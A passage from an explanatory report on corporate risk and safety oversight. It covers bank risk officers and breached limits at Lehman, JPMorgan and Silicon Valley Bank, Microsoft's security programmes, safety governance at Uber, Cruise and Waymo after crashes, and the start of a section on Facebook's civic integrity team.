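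An earlier paper that Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite also suggests that reporting lines matter. Banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, whereas having a risk committee made no difference. This paper also compared banks with one another, so it has the same weakness.

In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) used data from 2003 to 2018 to compare banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 with banks that did so later. They assumed that the later group acted because of the law rather than by choice. Risk did not fall at those banks. The banks that acted earlier had lower tail risk afterwards, although their shares were more volatile from day to day.

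Among the early adopters, raising the share of committee directors with risk expertise from none to half was also associated with a fall in non-performing loans of 0.25% of assets. That is a large fall, because such loans averaged about 0.5% of assets at banks with committees in 2006. However, banks that chose to appoint experts may have been more careful lenders anyway.

The disagreement about board oversight is harder to explain. Ellul and Yerramilli split their index and found that board oversight accounted for most of its association with lower tail risk in the crisis. Stulz and colleagues examined banks with more than $10 billion in assets over the same two years and found no such benefit, either from having a risk committee in 2006 or from having more experts on it. They used fewer banks, defined expertise differently and adjusted for other factors, and a finding that depends on such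 choices is weak evidence by itself.

In 2017 they also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks. The chairs dealt directly with their chief risk officers, often by telephone between meetings, and described questioning them closely. The chairs had an obvious interest in describing their work this way, but they also said that about half of their meeting time went on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. This could help explain why the required committees had so little effect, because even a committee that complied fully with the rules could have only half its time left for deciding whether the bank was taking too much risk.

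### Lehman, JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

Official inquiries into three banks describe what happened when they reached their risk limits. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 turned a financial crisis into a global one, had a respected risk department and a detailed system of limits. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that senior managers treated those limits as guidelines. They raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007, then to $3.5 billion and $4 billion as the firm bought more property and financed more takeovers.

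For part of 2007, Lehman also left one of its largest property investments out of the calculation. Including it would have put the firm over the limit immediately. That year Lehman moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a job in government relations, and it later gave the risk post to its chief financial officer. Valukas nonetheless concluded that the managers had stayed within the business judgement the law allows. Lehman had set the limits itself, and no law stopped it from changing them.

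JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives trades by its chief investment office in London. The bank had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee at the time, as Bank Director noted in *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* Before the financial crisis, it had earned one of the five highest scores on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

The risk staff detected the problem. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January it exceeded its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a very bad day. The bank temporarily raised a limit, and at the end of the month it adopted a new model that roughly halved the office's measured risk overnight. The breaches did not stop the traders, who then made their positions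 much larger. JPMorgan still made a record profit that year, so its defences against ruin held.

Silicon Valley Bank lent mainly to technology start-ups and failed in a bank run in March 2023. Its chief risk officer had stepped down in April 2022, and the bank took about eight months to fill the post. James Lam, a former chair of the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that Silicon Valley Bank had lacked a strong, independent risk officer. At E*Trade he had sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or fire the risk officer, or change the officer's pay, without the risk committee's consent.

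The vacancy can explain only part of the failure. The bank had bought most of its long-term bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer and interest rates were very low. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review reported that the bank had breached its own interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach by assuming that customers would keep their deposits in place for longer, which reduced the risk shown in its model without changing its assets or liabilities. Rising rates then cut the value of its bonds, and depositors withdrew their money far faster than the bank had assumed. A risk officer in post during 2022 could have challenged the new assumption and pressed the bank to protect itself against further rate rises, although this would have been expensive by then.

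In all three cases, the people in charge could end a breach without reducing the bank's positions. A limit is much weaker if the managers it restrains can change it or change how the bank calculates the risk it applies to.

### How risk officers gain influence

Bank filings show a risk officer's rank and pay, but not whether anyone consults the officer before a big decision. Anette Mikes, an accounting scholar, studied this by interviewing risk officers and watching them at work. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, she describes two ways they tried to become partners to the business. Some wanted to be strategic advisors, whose expertise influences important decisions. Others wanted to be strategic controllers, who build risk measures into how the bank judges its units' performance.

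A strategic controller might charge each trading desk for the risk it takes, so that a desk with large but dangerous profits earns a smaller bonus. This affects every trade without the officer's direct involvement. But it depends heavily on accurate risk measurements, which Pernell and her colleagues saw as the weakness in pursuing risk-adjusted returns. An advisor can raise dangers that no model includes, but only if senior managers want to listen. Mikes thought banks should be clear about which role they expected, because an approach that suited one bank could be wrong for another.

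Mikes, Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo later followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. In *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015), they concluded that a risk manager's influence depended only partly on formal position. It also depended on personal connections with decision-makers and on tools, such as reports and scenario exercises, that managers outside the risk department could understand and use. Risk managers had to keep adapting these tools to their colleagues' needs.

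These studies covered few banks and measured risk managers' influence rather than banks' losses, so they don't show whether the more influential risk managers made their banks safer. Close working relationships also carry a danger, because a risk officer who has spent months helping a desk design a product may find it hard to tell the board that the desk should not sell it.

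## Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing group

Microsoft stopped work over a risk in 2002, unlike JPMorgan, whose traders increased their positions while the bank's risk staff recorded repeated breaches. Microsoft took thousands of engineers off new Windows code because the product was not secure enough. A central security team then reviewed its products before release for more than a decade. Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group, which was responsible for this work, in 2014. Ten years later, a US government board judged the company's security culture inadequate.

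### The attacks behind the memo

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names three of the attacks that prompted the change. "I Love You" spread in May 2000 as an email attachment that sent itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. In July 2001, Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers in about 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, without anyone having to open a file. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier, but Windows 2000 Server installed the web server automatically, so many owners did not know they were running it. Nimda followed in September and spread by several routes.

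In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent two hours explaining such flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman and chief software architect, and gave him a book on secure programming that Howard had co-written. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates read it within days. On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every employee that when new features competed with security, "we need to choose security".

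The Register, which printed the memo, suspected that the initiative was a public relations exercise. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the company's top leadership.

### Two months without new code

The Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server product in February 2002. It planned to resume after a month, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002), but the halt lasted nearly two. Gates said in July that it had interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers and cost at least $100 million (Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*). NTCompatible quoted a Microsoft vice-president who gave the same cost but put the server team at close to 5,000 people. The cost per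 person is about $12,000 using Gates's headcount and $20,000 using the lower one. The higher figure is closer to two months' pay and overheads for an engineer, so some of the 8,500 may have stopped only for training.

The engineers took classes in secure programming and then searched the existing Windows code for flaws. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*, Microsoft postponed the server product and a test version of its SQL Server database because of the review. Executives clearly changed a decision when they halted development, since these teams had been writing new features until then. It is less clear that the review caused the postponement, because Directions on Microsoft warned at the time that other development problems could also have caused it. The product went on sale in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003.

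Gates and other senior executives made this decision. An existing security team organised much of the work, but its managers later wrote that the push would have been much harder without active support from senior executives.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft then turned the emergency review into a routine process called the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes this process, which was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. Howard told eWeek that this covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. The exceptions included games for young children.

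The process began with mandatory annual training for every engineer on these products. Graduates often knew about encryption but not about common programming mistakes such as the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Attackers can sometimes use the overflow to run their own code. When a team started planning a product, the central security team assigned it an adviser, known as a "security buddy", who stayed with the team until release.

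During design, the team carried out threat modelling, which means listing how someone could attack a product before it is built. For example, a team designing a feature for uploading documents to a shared server would list what an attacker might want (the documents, the administrator's password) and the ways in (the upload page, the search box). One threat is a file name so long that it overruns the server's memory. The team would judge how likely this is, decide to reject names over a certain length, and mark the upload code for extra testing. The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process, although its benefits hardly show up in bug counts because the product team never writes the faulty code.

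Engineers then used automated tools to scan the code for known kinds of mistake. "Fuzzing" programs fed it malformed input, such as thousands of damaged documents, to see whether it crashed. Engineers also read the riskiest parts line by line. Once the features were complete, the whole team spent a period working only on security, and reviewed code inherited from earlier versions.

The central team carried out the Final Security Review two to six months before the product was finished. Its reviewers questioned the product team and rechecked bugs that the team had dismissed as irrelevant to security. They also tested whether recent attacks on similar software would work, and tried to break into major products. If they found many flaws, the product team was supposed to find out why its earlier checks had failed, since fixing only those flaws would probably leave others like them. After release,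 Microsoft investigated each newly reported flaw and used what it learned to improve the tools.

### Who could block a release

No product covered by the policy could ship without the final review, so the central team could at least require one. It is less certain whether the team could also stop a release. Lipner and Howard write that the review is "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that it gives top management a picture of how well the product would withstand attack. But under guidance that Microsoft published in 2010, if the adviser and the product team could not agree, the adviser withheld approval and the product could not ship unless senior executives decided otherwise.

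According to Lipner and Howard, the first final review, of Windows Server 2003, significantly affected the product's default settings. Most editions no longer installed the web server unless the customer asked for it. This closed the route that Code Red had used against owners who never needed a web server. However, the example comes from the managers who ran the process and dates from only about a year after Gates's memo, so it is weaker evidence of what the reviewers could achieve in an ordinary year.

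### Fewer known flaws

In the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for its new web server, and that concerned an optional component. In January 2008, Jeff Jones of the Trustworthy Computing group reported 66 publicly known vulnerabilities in Windows Vista's first year, against 119 in Windows XP's first year, a fall of 45%. Microsoft also counted 3 vulnerabilities in SQL Server 2005 over three years, compared with 34 in SQL Server 2000. Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* credits the process with bringing critical vulnerabilities in 2011 to their lowest level in five years.

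These figures count the flaws people found and disclosed, which may be very different from the number that existed. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had warned within days of Gates's memo that progress on trustworthiness would be harder to judge than progress on features. Few businesses adopted Vista in its first year, so attackers had less reason to study it. But far more people were hunting for flaws in 2007 than in 2002, which would have made Vista look worse. Better searching can also raise the count even in unchanged software. IT Brew's *From early cloud to new AI, Microsoft’s Hayete Gallot has handled hype* reported that Microsoft's own engineers had found 16 of the flaws in its May 2026 update, and expected AI tools to push such numbers higher.

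A single missed flaw can also matter more than dozens of others. The Blaster worm of August 2003 exploited a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, although thousands of engineers had just spent two months looking for such mistakes. The counts leave out much of Microsoft's current business, because cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without disclosing them.

The halt may still have been good value. *What security push?*, a sceptical post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security centre, relays a Microsoft employee's unconfirmed claim that responding to a major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million. If that is right, the halt would have paid for itself by preventing about a hundred such flaws, before counting any savings for customers.

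### The break-up in 2014

In September 2014 Microsoft cut 2,100 jobs as part of a plan to cut about 18,000. An undisclosed number were in the Trustworthy Computing group, which by then ran the Security Development Lifecycle. The company divided the group's remaining staff between its Cloud and Enterprise division and its legal department, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014).

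Scott Charney, who had led the group, defended the change in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) and wrote that he had designed it himself. He argued that Microsoft had built its security process for boxed products released every three years, while cloud services changed constantly, sometimes with new features tested on live users. He expected staff inside the engineering division to make decisions faster. His team kept company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle.

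Charney had a real problem, because a review that starts months before release cannot work unchanged on a service that engineers update every week. But the new reporting line ran through the division that sold Microsoft's cloud services. If security staff wanted to delay a service, the executive who heard the dispute would also be responsible for that service's growth.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, explains how the hackers got in.

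When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, which works like a temporary pass. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. Anyone with the key can forge a token for any account it covers. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a separate flaw made it work for accounts at companies and government departments too. Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained it when the Board finished its review.

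The company should have retired the key years earlier. It replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had automated the process for business accounts but not for consumer ones, and it had no alarm for old keys still in use. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had written for a type of log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence.

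The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's corporate culture gave too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management. Other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months and corrected it only after the Board asked repeatedly. The Board quoted Gates's memo and wrote that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It advised Microsoft to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had improved substantially, much as Gates had done with Windows.

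### Whether the break-up was to blame

The Board did not mention the 2014 reorganisation in its findings on culture, and the dates make a simple link between the reorganisation and Microsoft's security failures doubtful. Microsoft had designed its consumer identity system more than twenty years before the review, so the weakness in how it replaced keys was present the whole time the Trustworthy Computing group existed. Hackers had attacked identity systems at Google and other companies in 2009 and at the security firm RSA in 2011. The Board found that other cloud companies redesigned their systems in response and that Microsoft did not do enough, although the Trustworthy Computing group still existed for at least three years after those attacks.

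Microsoft decided to stop replacing keys seven years after the break-up. The decision concerned how to run a service, so a review of new software before release might never have examined it. But Charney's group also had a separate programme for the security of live services, and a strong central team might have insisted that Microsoft finish automating key replacement before it stopped replacing keys manually. No public record shows whether anyone inside the company objected.

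Renee Dudley's 2024 investigation for ProPublica describes a warning from between those two dates. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, said that in 2016 he found a weakness in a product that organisations used to log in to cloud services. He said managers resisted telling customers how to protect themselves, partly because this could have hurt the company's chances of winning government business. The company's central response team also declined to treat the weakness as a flaw that needed fixing, so having a central team was not enough to get Harris's warning acted on. Russian hackers later exploited the weakness during the SolarWinds attacks, which came to light in December 2020. Microsoft defended its handling of security reports.

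The break-up probably made it more likely that such arguments would end in favor of commercial priorities, but it isn't mostly to blame for the 2023 intrusion. The move to cloud services had made the old method of review less useful, and Microsoft had postponed rebuilding its identity system both before and after the break-up.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported, and expanded it afterwards. *Security above all else* (2024) committed Microsoft to putting security ahead of all other features. The company also created deputy chief information security officers to work with the engineering teams. By September 2024, 13 deputies in the product groups reported to the central security office, according to GeekWire. This corrects the main weakness of the 2014 arrangement, because a deputy's superior is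 now outside the product group. Senior executives review progress every week and the board of directors every quarter. But Microsoft described the deputies as sharing responsibility with the engineers for managing risks, and did not mention any power to stop a release.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work on its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is about 22 times the engineering time of the 2002 halt, even if all 8,500 engineers stopped for two full months. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputed the company's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft had not halted development of its main products as it did in 2002.

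Part of senior executives' pay now depends on security. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller bonus in 2024 because of the security failures and received $5.2 million. GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) reported that his bonus rose to $9.56 million the next year, when the board cited new security initiatives among his achievements. According to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, financial results count for 70% of this bonus and operational performance for 30%. The operational part therefore came to about $3.4 million, less than 4% of his total pay, and security was only one factor in it. His pay fell to $90.6 million in 2026, and *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the fall to weaker Xbox revenue.

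Microsoft's latest progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives as having reached their targets, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress. The previous report covered 28 objectives, so about ten may be further behind. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that login protection designed to resist phishing covers 99.97% of combinations of users and devices, and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications.

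Microsoft chose and measured these figures itself, and they mostly count safeguards installed rather than attacks prevented. In July 2025, well into the initiative, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier update had not fully fixed.

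## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

A flaw in self-driving software can kill someone before the company knows about it. Uber had no safety department when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, had safety staff, but its executives kept the fleet running after a car dragged an injured woman in 2023. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published a formal method for deciding when its software is ready for the road.

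### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why neither the software nor the employee stopped the car.

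The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard merely to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

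Each of these choices had a practical reason. For example, switching from two operators per car to one a few months earlier allowed Uber to run more cars. But together the choices left a distracted person as the only backup for unfinished software, and nobody at Uber was responsible for assessing the combined risk. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who was responsible for the test programme, also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

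The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop paying attention. Uber had cameras pointing at them but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash.

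### The warning five days earlier

Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, had emailed its head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers on 13 March, according to The Information. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes him as writing that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February". Smart Cities Dive reported that Miller also put the collision rate at one every 15,000 miles and complained that the unit had been slow to investigate some incidents, including one in which a car drove onto the sidewalk.

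Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that Miller proposed putting a second person back in every car. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen the pedestrian, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television. Five days was a short time to retrain and reassign hundreds of operators, but Uber could have paused testing at once, as it did the day after the crash. Miller had no power to order a pause. Like the engineers at Babcock and Wilcox before Three Mile Island, he could only describe the danger and hope that someone more senior would act.

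### What Uber built before selling the unit

Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. Each car had two operators again, and a camera system that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation showed that Uber had fixed this failure, but gave little evidence about failures it had not yet seen.

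The company also set up a safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, and hired an experienced outsider to lead it. The department took over operator training and began building a safety management system like those airlines use. Uber (2020) told Congress in a letter that it had also published a framework for its safety case and appointed an outside board of safety experts. The board could review the unit's work and suggest changes, and any employee could ask for testing to stop, but neither had the authority to stop it. Uber also tightened its procedure for approving road tests.

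The record of the changes is unusually clear because the NTSB described the operation before and after them. But the new department did not cause the halt in testing, which came before the department existed. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor also suspended Uber's permission to test.

Uber told the NTSB that it expected to finish the safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that the unit was spending roughly $500 million a year and that investors had been urging Uber to reconsider. Because of the sale, the safety department never had to decide whether to hold back a large commercial launch. Some of the department's work survived the sale. Nat Beuse, quoted as the unit's head of safety in Transport Topics'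 *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, went on to lead safety at Aurora. Aurora published its own safety case framework in 2021 and started running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025.

### Cruise's day of briefings

By October 2023 Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet.

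Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. The report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew of it before that day's briefings for officials began. According to an employee's notes, a company lawyer called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly" in a preparatory meeting.

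Cruise's staff nonetheless planned to play a video of the collision and wait for questions. The internet connection kept failing during the briefing for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Much the same happened with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but the state regulator waited ten days for it. Meanwhile, Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

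At a meeting of senior leaders shortly after noon on 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a software fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the collision an extremely rare event.

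Vogt was probably right that the crash was rare, and another driver had caused the first impact. But he reportedly said it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a stopping place for up to 100 feet, so another victim could have been injured far worse. On 2 November, Cruise reported a recall of 950 vehicles and said it had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary. Grounding the fleet immediately might therefore have interrupted service for about a month. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October anyway, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere.

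Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that employees had meant to mislead them. Smith (2024) noted that GM was the firm's client as well as Cruise, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The investigators also did not interview the regulators or assess whether Cruise's safety processes were adequate. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging, which Quinn Emanuel treated as a failure of legal supervision. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

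### A chief safety officer after the event

Vogt left, as did leaders from several departments, including safety. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer and appointed Steve Kenner to it in February 2024. Kenner had led safety at the self-driving truck company Kodiak.

Kenner arrived too late to influence the decision to keep the fleet running or what Cruise told regulators. But a safety officer in his position could still set the tests the cars had to pass before driving without a human again, write rules for automatically grounding the fleet after a serious injury, and make one person responsible for telling regulators everything. During 2024 Cruise gradually resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, with people behind the wheel.

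Appointing a safety officer did not make Cruise's robotaxi business worth further investment to GM. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding the service and moved its technical work into driver-assistance features for ordinary cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then Waymo was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week, while Cruise had spent over a year without a driverless service. The collision and Cruise's handling of it probably contributed to GM's decision, so a safety officer would have helped Cruise far more if one had already had authority over the fleet on 3 October.

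### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo published its approach to safety before it had had a disaster. Its safety report (Waymo, 2020) covers tests of basic driving skills and common crash scenarios, as well as how the company manages fatigue among test drivers. Uber had no dedicated fatigue policy at the time of the Tempe crash. A technical paper by Nick Webb and colleagues from the same year as Waymo's report describes how Waymo decides whether its cars can drive without a human.

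Engineers examine three layers: the hardware (sensors, brakes and their backups), the software's driving, and the operation around the cars, such as maintenance and responses to incidents. They list what could go wrong in each layer and test the safeguards in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. In one kind of test, they put the software into simulated emergencies and compare it with a model of a sober human driver who never looks away. In 2022, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software 75%. The model driver is a demanding standard because many real drivers are tired or distracted, but Waymo built both the model and the simulation.

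In 2025 Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo published 12 criteria for approving a new version of the software. The criteria include the predicted number of collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic rules and how often the car holds up traffic. Judging each one separately stops a good average from hiding a weakness. For example, if a new version were predicted to have 10% fewer collisions but blocked fire engines twice as often, reviewers would still have to address the blocking before approving it.

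Safety staff assemble the evidence, and the Waymo Safety Board reviews it and settles disputed safety questions. The board's members are executives senior enough to hold back a release, but they also share responsibility for the company's growth, so the board is less independent than the safety department Uber created. Waymo's papers explain the criteria but don't give the pass marks or list releases that the board refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has changed any decisions.

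### The crash record

In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. The study covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The human crash figures came from the same areas, and the researchers adjusted them for where in each city Waymo's cars drove.

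| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% fewer |

There were so few serious crashes that the true reduction in the first row could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction over 127 million miles up to September 2025. Most of the paper's authors worked for Waymo, but a separate study with the insurer Swiss Re similarly found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers did.

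Even 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. There are about 1.26 deaths on US roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one death over that distance.

Researchers also cannot tell from this comparison what the Safety Board contributed. Waymo's cars have better sensors than human eyes, have no driver who might be drunk or texting, and mostly avoided freeways in these years. They might have done almost as well if a single cautious engineer had approved every release. To isolate the board's effect, researchers would need to know which versions it rejected and how those versions would have driven. A low crash rate also does not prove that a company handles newly discovered dangers well, since Cruise's executives relied on a good overall record when they declined to ground the fleet.

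### School buses and other gaps

In May 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles because their software had driven some of them into chains, gates and similar barriers. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. NHTSA opened an investigation into this more serious problem in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of the cars doing so.

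The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, at least five of which happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software again. The district kept recording violations, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

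None of the Austin violations had injured a child, so they would not have raised the injury rates in the crash comparison. Obeying traffic rules was one of Waymo's published criteria, yet the approved software broke the school bus rule, and the school district's bus cameras revealed how often. Like Cruise in October 2023, Waymo preferred to keep driving while it worked on a fix.

Later that January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously outside a school at drop-off time, a question Waymo's comparison does not cover.

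## Facebook's civic integrity team

Until December 2020, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had a team of about 300 people who tried to stop the site from being used to mislead voters or incite violence. A social network has a less clear incentive to prevent harm than a self-driving car company, which can lose its permit when one of its cars injures someone. A false rumour that millions of people share also raises the activity figures by which the social network judges its products, and many of the team's remedies reduced sharing, commenting or the growth of groups.

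The Civic Integrity team grew out of a smaller group that built tools such as voting reminders. It began working on abuse of the site after the 2016 US election, when Russian operatives used Facebook to try to influence voters. Time reported that the team's leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, regularly referred to an oath that committed the team to keeping people safe and defusing angry polarisation.

Much of the evidence about the team comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on it and shared more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) publishes many of them. Haugen accuses the company of putting growth before safety, and she chose what to copy, so the collection may over-represent frustrated staff. A congressional committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol obtained other company records,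 which its staff described in a leaked draft memo (January 6th Select Committee, 2023). The committee left most of the memo out of its final report.

According to the memo, staff warned in early 2020 that Americans might use fake accounts to spread election falsehoods. They rated this risk "very high" because Facebook had concentrated on foreign interference. That August, presenters told colleagues that about 70 of the 100 most-viewed political groups were unfit to recommend to users. Facebook then built a tool to pick out dangerous groups for human review, and by December the company had removed 400 groups whose posts had drawn more than a billion views.

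### A feed that rewarded comments

In January 2018 Facebook redesigned its news feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the points system Facebook used to measure success. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how well the people knew each other. A family photograph with 200 likes would score 200 points, while a post with ten likes and ten substantial angry comments would score 310.

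Facebook said it introduced the new ranking formula because people felt better when they talked to friends than when they passively watched videos. It also had a commercial reason, since comments and sharing had declined throughout 2017. The formula slowed the fall in comments, but the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get noticed. One Polish party estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its total. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change had not caused them.

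### Testing and review

Staff who wanted to change the feed usually started with an experiment. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, describes a month-long test in most of the countries the company considered at greatest risk of violence. It covered 4% of users there. A quarter of them kept the normal feed, and the rest received one of three changes:

- a speed limit on posts that were moving quickly from person to person
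- less prominence for posts that had already passed through at least two rounds of sharing
- an end to the boost for posts that people further along the chain were likely to share

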